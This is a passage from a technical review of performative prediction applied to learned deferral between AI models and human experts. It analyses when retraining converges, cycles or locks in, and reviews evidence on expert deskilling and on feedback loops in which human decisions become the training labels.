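A similar argument shows that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound doesn't require $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, so it also applies to stable models that retraining never reaches.

Let $d$ now be the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least $\gamma d^2/2$, because the stable model minimizes the loss on those data. But the optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the change it causes in the data must lower its loss by at least $\gamma d^2/2$. The data move by at most $\varepsilon d$, which lowers the loss by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Therefore $\gamma d^2/2\le L\varepsilon d$, which gives $d\le 2L\varepsilon/\gamma$.

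The proof uses only the fact that the optimal model gains at least as much from the change in the data as it loses on the stable model's data. In the worked example the gain is about three times the loss, so the bound is loose. The expert's errors count only on the cases she receives, so $L$ can be the optimal share of 0.409 instead of 1. This lowers the bound from 1.2 to 0.49, which is still about three times the actual distance.

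A stable policy with a known distance from the optimum may still be the best that developers can get. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that meets all the conditions for retraining to converge but has a concave performative risk, so gradient descent on that risk could end up at the wrong extreme.

### Whether deferral systems meet the conditions

In the worked example the developers adjust a single number, and the error rate is strongly convex in that number. Real deferral systems are usually neural networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss is convex in the network's scores, but not strongly convex, because adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. It isn't even convex in the network's parameters. Linear models don't automatically have strongly convex losses either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*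 points out that neither the squared loss nor the logistic loss is strongly convex at every data point unless the developers add a regularizer.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding the regularizer $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$, which penalizes moving away from the initial model $\theta_0$. With a suitable $\alpha$, retraining converges, and the resulting performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$.

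The penalty also changes where retraining settles. In the worked example, a penalty with $\alpha=0.5$ for moving away from the first policy halves the factor to 0.3. But the first policy deferred 90% of cases, so the share of cases deferred settles at 69.2%, and team accuracy settles at 79.8% instead of 82.9%. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

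Hard thresholds are another problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* describes public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A student just below the cutoff is much more likely to graduate than one just above it. According to the paper, thresholds like this make the distribution map discontinuous, so no finite $\varepsilon$ exists.

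A deferral rule is also a threshold, but whether it causes a jump depends on how the model's confidence is distributed across cases. If the distribution is smooth and an expert reacts to her total workload, a slightly higher threshold sends her slightly more work. Her accuracy then changes gradually, even though each case goes either to her or to the model. The jump returns when many cases have the same confidence, as did the films with the ambiguous shadow, which a refit either moved as a group or didn't move.

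The theorem also assumes that each refit sees the whole distribution, but developers have only a finite sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove a finite-sample version under the stricter condition $\varepsilon<\gamma/(2\beta)$. The factor of two appears because the proof allows sampling error to shift the data by as much as the reaction does. Retraining then reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there with high probability. For a neighbourhood of radius $\delta$ and data with $m$ dimensions, the required sample grows like $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^m$, which is impossibly large for data such as X-ray images.

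Retraining can do better than this bound suggests if the developers need to learn only one number. The worked example doesn't meet the stricter condition, since 0.3 is more than 0.25. But if the developers estimate the expert's accuracy from 400 deferred cases in each round, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points near the stable policy, which moves the next share by about 4. These errors partly carry over from round to round, so in the long run the share varies around 56.3% with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of the changes from one refit to the next are therefore due to noise rather than the expert's reaction.

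### Sensitivity to predictions instead of parameters

Two neural networks can have very different parameters and still make identical predictions. A radiologist who receives the same films from both has no way to tell them apart, so distance between parameters is a poor measure of what she reacts to. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the model's prediction function $f$. Their sensitivity condition is

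$$\chi^2\big(D(f'),D(f)\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert f-f'\rVert^2.$$

The norm on the right measures the average distance between the two models' predictions over the original data. The $\chi^2$ divergence on the left sums the squared changes in each data point's probability, each divided by that point's probability under $f$. It is infinite if one model leads to data that were impossible under the other, so it is a stricter measure of shift than the earth mover's distance. Mofakhami and colleagues show with an example that they need the stricter measure. With the earth mover's distance and their other assumptions unchanged, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

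In exchange, the loss has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which is true of the squared loss even when a deep network makes the predictions. Let $M$ be the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. Let $C$ limit how much distances between predictions can change when the distribution of cases shifts. If any average of two available prediction functions is also available, each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

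$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}.$$

A network with a fixed architecture doesn't satisfy this requirement, since the average of two such networks usually doesn't have the same architecture. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for the squared loss. If twice the factor above is less than one, retraining reaches a neighbourhood of the stable model whose size is proportional to $\kappa$, the error with which the network can approximate the best predictor. A larger network can reduce $\kappa$.

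They tested this on a public credit-scoring dataset, with a small two-layer network as the bank's model. Simulated applicants with a higher predicted risk of default were more likely to have their easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, redrawn at random. A constant $\delta$ set the strength of this reaction, with smaller values meaning stronger reactions. The theorem guarantees that retraining settles for $\delta$ above about 0.67, and it did settle at 0.7 and 0.9. The theorem does not cover the two stronger reactions they tried, 0.4 and 0.1.

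In some ways this version fits deferral better. It allows neural networks, and one of its conditions becomes trivial if the policy changes only the expert's answers, because the distribution of cases then never shifts and $C=1$. The $\chi^2$ divergence is also finite as long as the expert is sometimes right and sometimes wrong under every policy.

An expert reacts to the cases she receives, which depend on the model's deferral decisions, not on its predictions. If the model's confidence on a thousand films moves from just above the deferral threshold to just below it, the predictions hardly change, but the radiologist has a thousand more films to read. Mofakhami and colleagues recognise that people often react to decisions, but leave this sensitivity for future work.

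Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem can also be too pessimistic when it does apply. Suppose the developers in the worked example predict the expert's accuracy with a squared loss and keep their estimates between 65% and 95%. Raising an estimate by one point sends her 2% more of the cases and lowers her accuracy by 0.6 points. With $\gamma=\beta=1$, Perdomo and colleagues' theorem gives the correct factor of 0.6. Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem gives a factor of about 1.6, which is too large to guarantee that retraining settles. The $\chi^2$ divergence causes most of the difference, because it gives more weight to a change in the expert's error rate when she makes few errors.

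### Results under weaker conditions

Several later papers change the retraining procedure or relax its goal. None of them studies learned deferral, but the worked example shows what they could add.

Keeping older data can help retraining settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) builds on the prediction-based theory and trains each new model on the average of the last two datasets. With $C$ close to 1, this guarantees convergence for factors up to about 1.155, instead of 1. Averaging can help more when an expert gets worse with more work, because her good and bad rounds alternate and averaging cancels much of the swing. In the linear example, averaging two rounds makes retraining settle for any factor below 2. Retraining would therefore settle at the hospital whose model had its confidence between 65% and 90%, where the factor was 1.2.

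The condition is also easier to meet if only part of the data reacts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the data doesn't depend on the model, the factor is multiplied by $1-\alpha$. For example, if half of the experts in a pool read equally well under any workload and the other half tire as before, the pool's average accuracy falls half as fast, and the factor drops from 0.6 to 0.3.

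When the factor exceeds 1, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete even when the factor is only slightly above 1, which makes it as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm for either problem. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model, so experts who react in simple ways wouldn't make the problem easy.

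The difficulty comes from having many parameters, though. If the developers adjust only the deferral share, they can find the stable share by bisection. At a share of 50%, the expert in the worked example is right 80% of the time, so a refit would raise the share to 60%, and the stable share must be above 50%. At 75%, a refit would lower the share to 45%, so the stable share must be lower than 75%. Each trial halves the range, and seven trials narrow it to less than one point. This works however steeply her accuracy falls, as long as it falls without jumps and the measurements are precise enough.

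*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids the hardness result by allowing the developers to choose at random among several models. The random choice is stable if no single model would have done better on the resulting data. By the paper's main theorem, if a sequence of $T$ deployed models has small regret compared with the best single model in hindsight, then picking one of the $T$ models at random is stable up to an error equal to the regret divided by $T$. The theorem makes no assumption about how people react, so it also covers hard thresholds.

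Ordinary retraining has low regret if each refit uses all the data collected so far and the loss is strongly convex. The error then shrinks roughly like $(\log T)/T$. In the worked example, weighting every past round equally gives deferral shares of 90%, 36%, 52.2%, 54.4%, 55.1% and 55.5%. The large swings stop after the first refit, and the share rises gradually towards 56.3%.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces the number of models developers must deploy. Farina and Perdomo note that a social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm repeatedly narrows the set of candidate models, much like the bisection above. For a model with $d$ parameters and an error of at most $\delta$, it needs roughly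 $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, whereas the number under the earlier method grows as a power of $1/\delta$. If the original theorem's conditions hold with a factor of at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself stable, so the developers don't need to randomize. This is true even when the factor is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

This number of deployments is realistic for a hospital that tunes only a few thresholds, because $d$ is small, but not for a network with millions of parameters. The algorithm also requires a convex loss, and Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which not even an approximately stable mixture exists.

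Mixtures also raise a practical problem, because the theory assumes that the data depend on the particular model drawn from the mixture. If a hospital drew a deferral policy each morning, a radiologist who recovers overnight would respond to that day's workload, as the theory assumes. But if her accuracy depends on her workload over several months, her answers each day reflect the whole mixture, and the basic guarantee no longer applies.

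Work on online deferral already uses regret. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) defines it as the total cost of a sequence of deferral decisions, including consultation fees, minus the cost of the best fixed rule in hindsight. If a deferral method had low regret even when the expert's answers depended on the current rule, the theorem on online algorithms could turn it into a stable mixture of deferral policies. There seems to be no published proof of this. The two results can't simply be combined, because the theorem requires an algorithm that chooses each model deterministically, while developers who see the expert's answers only on deferred cases would normally have to defer some cases at random to learn how she does on the rest.

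## When retraining cycles or locks in

The convergence theorem requires a smooth loss, a strongly convex loss, and data that don't react too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their counterexamples, the model is a single number $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the outcome is $y=\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $\beta y\theta$. For a given outcome, this loss is linear in $\theta$, so it isn't strongly convex and its minimum is at one end of the range. After a positive outcome, retraining gives $\theta=-1$, which makes the next outcome negative, and retraining again gives $\theta=1$. The model alternates between these two values forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is, even though $\theta=0$ is stable.

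The radiologist with the ambiguous films fits this pattern. The model can't tell these films apart and is right on 80% of them. Suppose her accuracy on them falls linearly from 85% when she gets very few to 75% when she gets them all. If the developers measure her accuracy as $\hat a$, they expect an error rate of $0.2(1-q)+(1-\hat a)q$ when she gets a share $q$ of these films. This is also linear in $q$, so the refit sends her either all the films or none. Sending her half would be stable, because she and the model would then both be right 80% of the time, but a refit from any other share would send her all or none.

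If the reaction has a jump, there may be no stable policy. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Each refit predicts the last outcome, which makes the next outcome the opposite. An expert who reads carefully until her caseload reaches some limit, and then skims, could have a similar effect.

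Their simulation of loan applicants shows the same change from convergence to failure. It used credit records for 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features to suit the bank's classifier. Retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly. In a version with only two features, strong reactions made the classifier oscillate.

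### Two experts whose policies never settle

Cycles also occur when the model's confidence varies smoothly across cases. For example, the expert who rations her effort can give full attention to 30% of all cases. If the developers defer 90% of cases to her, her accuracy falls to 65%, and the refit cuts her share to 30%. Her accuracy then returns to 95%, so the next refit raises her share back to 90%.

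For any share $q$ between 30% and 90%, the expert's effort per case is $e=0.3/q$, so the next refit gives a share of $0.9e=0.27/q$, and the one after that gives $q$ again. The hospital therefore alternates between two shares, such as 45% and 60%, unless it starts at the stable share of 52.0%. Nearby shares don't converge to any of these cycles, so errors in measuring her accuracy would move the hospital from one cycle to another.

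An expert who tires quickly produces a cycle that does attract. The expert in the first worked example lost 3 points of accuracy for every 10 points of deferral share. Suppose she loses 6 points instead, but never does worse than guessing:

$$a(q)=\max(0.5,\ 0.95-0.6q).$$

When 90% of cases are deferred to the expert, she does no better than guessing, so the refit defers nothing. With no cases to tire her, she would be right 95% of the time, so the next refit defers 90%. The stable share is 40.9%, but retraining moves the share away from it. A hospital that starts at 45% moves to 36.0%, 46.8%, 33.8% and 49.4% over the next four refits. After 13 refits it defers nothing, and from then on it alternates between 0% and 90%.

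| Expert | Deferral share | Expert's accuracy in use | Forecast team accuracy | Realised team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rations her effort | 90% | 65.0% | 95.3% | 68.3% |
| Rations her effort | 30% | 95.0% | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| Tires quickly | 90% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 54.8% |
| Tires quickly | 0% | – | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Each forecast is correct for the expert as she was in the previous round. With the expert who rations her effort, team accuracy averages 77.3% over the cycle, compared with 81.8% under the stable policy. With the expert who tires quickly, team accuracy averages 64.9%, 10 points worse than using the model alone.

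That last cycle depends on someone measuring the expert's accuracy when she receives no cases. The logs can't show this because they contain no answers from her. If the developers run an annotation study, they measure 95% and the cycle continues. Otherwise, their latest estimate is the 50% from when she was overloaded, so they leave every case to the model indefinitely and the team's accuracy stays at 75%. Locking in is better here than cycling, but the stable policy would reach 79.2% and the best policy 81.0%.

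### Why steep falls in accuracy cause cycles

If the model's confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, each refit multiplies the distance from a nearby stable policy by $2a'(q)$, a factor whose sign matters as well as its size.

- Between $-1$ and $1$, the distance shrinks and retraining settles if it starts close enough.
- Below $-1$, each refit overshoots the stable share by more than the last one did, and the share ends up in a cycle.
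- Above $1$, the share moves steadily away from the stable policy in whichever direction it started.

For this model, the expert's policy therefore cycles if she loses more than 5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of deferral share. The convergence theorem doesn't distinguish a cycle from a steady departure, because its sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move but not in which direction.

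If accuracy always falls as workload rises, retraining in the long run either settles at one share or alternates between two. A higher share now means a lower share after one refit, and so a higher share after two. If the share rises over one pair of refits, it therefore can't fall over the next pair. Every second share moves in only one direction, and because shares stay between 0% and 100%, these shares approach a limit. The shares after odd-numbered refits and those after even-numbered refits approach either the same limit, which is the stable share, or two different ones.

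In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove a result of this kind for medical risk scores. Suppose a certain drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission, and a score reflects this. Doctors use the score to take high-risk patients off the drug, so fewer of them are admitted. Analysts then fit a new score to patients' records from before the doctors acted and their outcomes afterwards, and this score underestimates the drug's danger. If it replaces the old one, doctors have less reason to stop prescribing the drug, and the risk of admission rises again.

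Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. For patients with the same recorded characteristics, they write each new score as a function of the last, $\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$. A higher score leads to more intervention, which lowers observed risk, so $h$ is decreasing and has exactly one fixed point. If the slope of $h$ there is below $-1$, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly at the fixed point. The scores settle if doctors' actions respond only mildly to the score and patients' risk responds only mildly to those actions.

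Liley and colleagues assume that every score fits the latest data perfectly, so statistical error plays no part in this result. They also assume that each round involves new patients and that the analysts ignore all earlier rounds. A low measured risk is partly due to treatment, just as an expert's high measured accuracy may be partly due to a light workload. According to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), heavier intervention makes the bias worse, so the more doctors act on a score, the more it misleads the analysts who update it.

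Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the score can lead to worse performance in use. The expert who rations her effort is an example. When 30% of cases are deferred to her, she is right on 95% of them. Developers who measure this accuracy correctly then defer 90% of cases, and the team's accuracy falls to 68.3%. Developers who mistakenly measured her accuracy as 80% would defer 60% of cases, and the team's accuracy would reach 79.5%.

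### Several systems and chaos

One expert may receive cases from more than one deferral system. Suppose two systems of equal size, with shares $q_1$ and $q_2$, both send cases to the expert from the first worked example. Her accuracy is $0.95-0.3(q_1+q_2)$, and again never falls below 50%. Either system alone would settle at a share of 56.3%. But if both start at 90% and refit at the same time, they behave like one system with the expert who tires quickly, so both shares alternate between 90% and 0%. Each team of developers has correct data on her accuracy but may not know how many cases the other system is sending. If the teams take turns refitting and leave her time to adjust in between, both shares settle at 40.9%.

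Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study many learners who all try to predict the same outcome. Their example is a market in which hedge funds forecast prices and trade on their forecasts, which moves the prices. Each learner $i$ fits a linear model $\theta^i$ and has an influence $\lambda_i$ on the outcome, which for a hedge fund could be its capital. The outcome for features $x$ is

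$$y=\Big\langle\theta^0-\sum_i\lambda_i\theta^i,\ x\Big\rangle+\text{noise}.$$

The minus sign means that a change in the predictions moves the outcome in the opposite direction, much as deferring more cases to a tired expert makes her less accurate. In each round, the learners take a step towards a better model instead of refitting completely, and a learning rate sets the size of the step.

Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any given amount of influence, learning converges if the learning rates are small enough. In their setting the stable models are also the optimal ones. But they also show that for any fixed learning rate, learning can become chaotic once the total influence $\sum_i\lambda_i$ is large enough, even with only two features. By chaos they mean Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that any two of them lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily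 close together but also keep moving apart. Even learners with small learning rates can therefore become unpredictable if enough of them join, and a single learner with enough influence can also produce chaos.

Could a single deferral system become chaotic? It can't if the developers adjust only the share and the expert's accuracy only falls with workload, because the share then settles or alternates between two values. An expert who needs some cases to stay in practice but can also be overloaded might have an accuracy that rises and then falls. Take the invented response

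$$a(q)=0.5+1.8\,q(1-q).$$

The expert in this example guesses if she gets no cases, is right 95% of the time if she gets half of them, and guesses again if she gets them all. Each refit changes her share of cases from $q$ to $3.6\,q(1-q)$. This is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. From 50%, her share goes to 90%, 32%, 79%, 60%, 86% and 42%. It keeps alternating between a low value of 32% to 60% and a high one of 79% to 90%, but never settles into a repeating cycle. An expert would have to react very strongly to behave like this, and developers with a few years of quarterly data couldn't distinguish chaos from an ordinary cycle with sampling noise.

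### When practice makes the expert better

If accuracy rises with practice, a refit pushes the share further in the direction it has already moved. Suppose the expert's accuracy is

$$a(q)=0.4+0.8q,$$

but never below 50% or above 95%. She gains 8 points of accuracy for every 10 points of deferral share until she reaches one of these limits. With the same model as before, the refit is

$$q_{t+1}=1.6\,q_t-0.2,$$

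within the range from 0% to 90%.

There can be more than one stable policy, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, and here there are three. When 90% of cases are deferred, the expert is right on 95% of them, which justifies deferring 90%. The team is then right on 95.3% of all cases, and this is also the best possible policy. When no cases are deferred, the expert is out of practice and would be right half the time, which justifies deferring none, and the team is right on 75%. The third stable policy defers one third of cases, and the team is right on 77.8%, but retraining moves away from this policy because each round multiplies small deviations from it by a factor of 1.6.

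| Refits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share, starting at 35% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 61.3% | 78.1% | 90.0% |
| Share, starting at 32% | 32.0% | 31.2% | 29.9% | 27.9% | 24.6% | 19.4% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

Two hospitals that start three points apart end up with a 20-point difference in team accuracy. Sampling error alone could determine which outcome a hospital reaches. If the developers estimate the expert's accuracy from 400 cases near the dividing point, the standard error of the next share is almost 5 percentage points.

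An annotation study wouldn't reveal the problem at the hospital that defers nothing. It would confirm the estimate of the expert's accuracy, because she really has lost her skill, whereas a study of the expert who tired quickly would show that her accuracy at zero load differed from the old estimate. A trial that deferred 25% of cases for long enough for the expert to adjust wouldn't help much either. She would be right on 60% of those cases, and the team's overall accuracy would reach 75.9%, slightly better than the model alone, but the next refit would cut her share to 20%, and later ones would return it to zero. The hospital would have to raise her share above one third and hold it there while she improved before refitting could raise it further.

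Skill probably doesn't vanish or return within a quarter, so a hospital might have time to correct a bad policy. Suppose the expert's accuracy moves 30% of the way towards $a(q)$ each quarter, as in the earlier example of gradual adjustment. She starts at 95%, but the hospital caps her share of cases at 20% to save money, which would eventually bring her accuracy down to 56%. When the hospital lifts the cap, refitting restores her share and her skill if her accuracy is above 66.7%, and permanently removes the rest of her cases if it is below. Her accuracy is 69.4% after three quarters and 65.4% after four, so she recovers if the hospital lifts the cap after the third quarter but not if it waits for the fourth.

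### Skill and reliance in a dynamic model

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a similar trap in continuous time. In their model a person decides how much work to give to an AI, so delegation goes in the opposite direction from deferral, and nobody retrains the AI. The person's skill $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and so does reliance $p$, the fraction of tasks that goes to the AI. The AI's skill is $s_A$. Two equations give the rates of change of skill and reliance:

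$$\dot s=s(1-s)\big[(1-p)(1-s)-\Delta\,p\,s\big],$$

$$\dot p=\kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-s)^2-(1-s_A)^2\big].$$

In the skill equation, $(1-p)(1-s)$ represents learning from practice, which is greatest when the person does most of the work and still has a lot to learn. The term $\Delta ps$ represents forgetting, which increases with the share of delegated work and scales with $\Delta$. In the reliance equation, $(1-s)^2$ is the person's expected loss on a task and $(1-s_A)^2$ is the AI's. Reliance therefore grows while the person is worse than the AI and shrinks while the person is better, at a speed set by $\kappa$. The factors $s(1-s)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

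If reliance is fixed, skill approaches the same level from every starting point,

$$s=\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

With $\Delta=2$, someone who always delegates half of their tasks ends up with a skill of one third. Once reliance responds to performance, two outcomes attract nearby paths: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation.

A saddle lies between them, a resting point that almost every nearby path leaves. There the person is exactly as good as the AI, so reliance doesn't change, and practice balances forgetting. A slight loss of skill makes the AI look better, which raises reliance, reduces practice and causes further loss. A slight gain has the opposite effect. The only paths that lead into the saddle lie on a single curve, which Huang and Vishnoi prove divides the square of possible starting points in two. People who start above the curve, where reliance is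 high relative to skill, lose their skill, while those who start below it reach full skill. The curve rises with skill, so beginners can delegate less than experienced people before they end up losing their skill.

Solving the equations numerically with the paper's default settings ($s_A=0.5$, $\kappa=3$ and $\Delta=2$) gives different outcomes for two people who both start with a skill of 0.4. The one who initially delegates 20% of tasks reaches full skill. The one who initially delegates 30% improves to about 0.43, then declines and ends up delegating everything.

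A better AI makes this decline more likely. Raising $s_A$ doesn't change the skill equation, but it increases the growth of reliance at every combination of skill and reliance. More reliance means less practice and so lower skill, which increases reliance further, so a better AI never leaves the person with more skill at any later time. Anyone who would have lost their skill with the weaker AI still loses it, and some people who would have kept it now lose it too. If $s_A$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the numerical example, the person who started by delegating 20% also ends up delegating everything. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for every starting point strictly inside the square, some AI is good enough to have this effect.

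The person may not notice the loss for a long time. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first, but eventually does worse than they would have without it. In Huang and Vishnoi's simulations, the time before this happens can grow sharply as the AI improves. The comparison depends on the model's generous assumption that everyone who works without AI eventually becomes perfect. If people could never reach the AI's level, delegating everything wouldn't reduce performance in the long run.

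Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as stylised and don't fit it to human data. They find the same two outcomes in several variants, including one in which people learn from the AI's answers, but they support many of these results with simulations instead of proofs.

The same mechanism applies to deferral, with refits in place of the person's changing reliance. Developers send the expert more cases when she has recently done well, and more cases give her more practice. In the practice example above, a better model also makes her skill easier to lose. Suppose the model's confidence is spread evenly from 60% to 100% instead of 50% to 100%. The dividing share then rises from one third to one half. A hospital that starts by sending her 40% of cases would have reached 95.3% team accuracy with the weaker model. With the better one, refits reduce her share to 30%, then 10%, then zero, and team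 accuracy ends up at 80%.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people compare their average performance with the AI's. A deferral rule compares the expert with the model case by case, which gives her some protection they don't have, because even a rusty expert keeps some work if she is still better than the model on its hardest cases. If the expert in the practice example never fell below 60% accuracy, a low start would leave her with 20% of cases, and she and the original model together would reach 76.0% accuracy.

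### Evidence that experts lose skill

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The study had no control group, so other changes at the centres over the same period could have contributed to the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research rather than proof of skill loss.

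A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The main measure was the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

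| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference in either group between the periods before and after AI use, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

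The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, the detection rate would fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below this interval, though the two studies counted different growths and the Polish figure doesn't adjust for differences between patients.

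Neither study tests what happens when an expert gets fewer cases. The endoscopists still performed every colonoscopy themselves, so if AI weakened their skill, it did so by changing how they searched, whereas a deferral system takes away whole cases. AI-supported reading did reduce workload in a Swedish mammography trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez also reviews. The number of readings fell by 44%, and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But the detection rate measures the combined performance of radiologists and AI, which could improve even if the radiologists' own skill declined.

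In the practice example, practice alone would lock the expert out only if losing cases reduced her accuracy much more than the Polish study found, or if the model's confidence were concentrated in a narrow range. With confidence spread from 50% to 100%, retraining moves away from a stable policy only if the expert gains more than 5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of deferral share. If losing half of her cases lowered her accuracy by 6 points, the size of the fall in detection in the Polish study, the factor would be about 0.24 and retraining would settle within a few rounds.

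## When the expert's decisions are also the training labels

In every example so far, the developers eventually learned the right answer to each case, so they could count the expert's mistakes. Many organisations can't do this. Finding out what was wrong with a patient may take several specialists, so a healthcare company will often train its model on the doctor's diagnosis instead. If an earlier version of the model influenced that diagnosis, there is a second feedback loop, because the new version learns from decisions that partly came from the old one. Retraining can then settle on wrong answers that the model and the expert share.

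### Improvement and harm

Sühr and colleagues study this loop in a setting where a firm trains each model on the solutions people submitted when they had the previous model's advice. Their theory initially assumes that the firm has enough data to match those solutions perfectly.

Let $U$ be the model's true quality, which the firm can't observe. The people who use the model reach an average quality of

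$$\Delta(U)=U+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the amount they add to the model's quality or take away from it. Sühr and colleagues call $\Delta$ the collaborative characteristic function. On a graph with the model's quality on the horizontal axis and the quality of people's decisions on the vertical axis, the 45-degree line marks the points where people do exactly as well as the model. Where the curve is above this line, people improve on the advice, and the next model is better than the last. Where it is below, they make the advice worse, and so the next model is worse too.

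For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and doctors who use it are right 78% of the time. The next model copies their decisions, so it is right 78% of the time. If doctors reach 83% with that model, the one after it starts at 83%. This continues until the curve meets the line, where doctors no longer improve on the model's accuracy.

Sühr and colleagues prove that if people never do worse than the model they are using, quality never falls from one round to the next, because each model is as good as the last round's decisions. Quality then reaches a stable point after a finite number of rounds, because it has a maximum and changes below some minimum size are not counted. By the same argument, if people never do better than the model, quality never rises and also reaches a stable point. Neither result guarantees that the stable point is close to the truth.

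A real curve could be above the line in some places and below it in others. If it is continuous, it meets the line at least once and possibly several times. Suppose a rising curve meets the line at 70%, 80% and 90%, and people improve on models between 80% and 90% but make models between 70% and 80% worse. A hospital that launches a model with 82% accuracy will end up at 90%, while one that starts at 78% will end up at 70%. Both end points are stable in much the same way as a performatively stable policy, since another refit doesn't change the quality. Neither hospital can tell from its own records which end point it has reached.

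In practice, a new model won't match people's decisions perfectly. If every refit loses two points of quality, people have to add two points to keep the system's quality the same. A new model could also be better than the decisions it learned from. Sühr and colleagues represent both cases by tilting the 45-degree line.

### The knapsack experiment

To estimate the curve, Sühr and colleagues needed a task that people find hard but a computer can solve exactly. They chose the knapsack problem, in which participants choose from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The score is the value packed as a percentage of the best possible value. Picking items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

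The study had 1,408 participants, recruited online in the UK. The researchers excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the back button, which left 1,289. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw solutions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

Participants who saw the weakest model's solutions scored 89.4% on average, and those who saw the strongest model's scored 92.6%. A comparable group without advice scored 90.9%, so the weakest model may have made people slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants scored 17.5 points higher than the weakest model itself, but only 0.5 points higher than the strongest, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that retraining would settle at about 92%.

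The estimated curve is very flat, since 20 extra points of model quality raised people's scores by only about three. If we draw a straight line between the two end results and a firm launches the weakest model, its model would reach 89% after one refit and 92% after two, then settle just below 93%. That is almost two points better than people scored without advice, so in this task learning from people's decisions would help, even if the first model was poor.

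The models' advice would help more if participants used it better. The screen showed the value of their own solution next to that of the model's, so they could have submitted whichever was higher, but they sometimes submitted a worse one. They lost more value this way as the models improved. Doctors have a harder task, because no screen can show them which of two diagnoses is closer to the truth.

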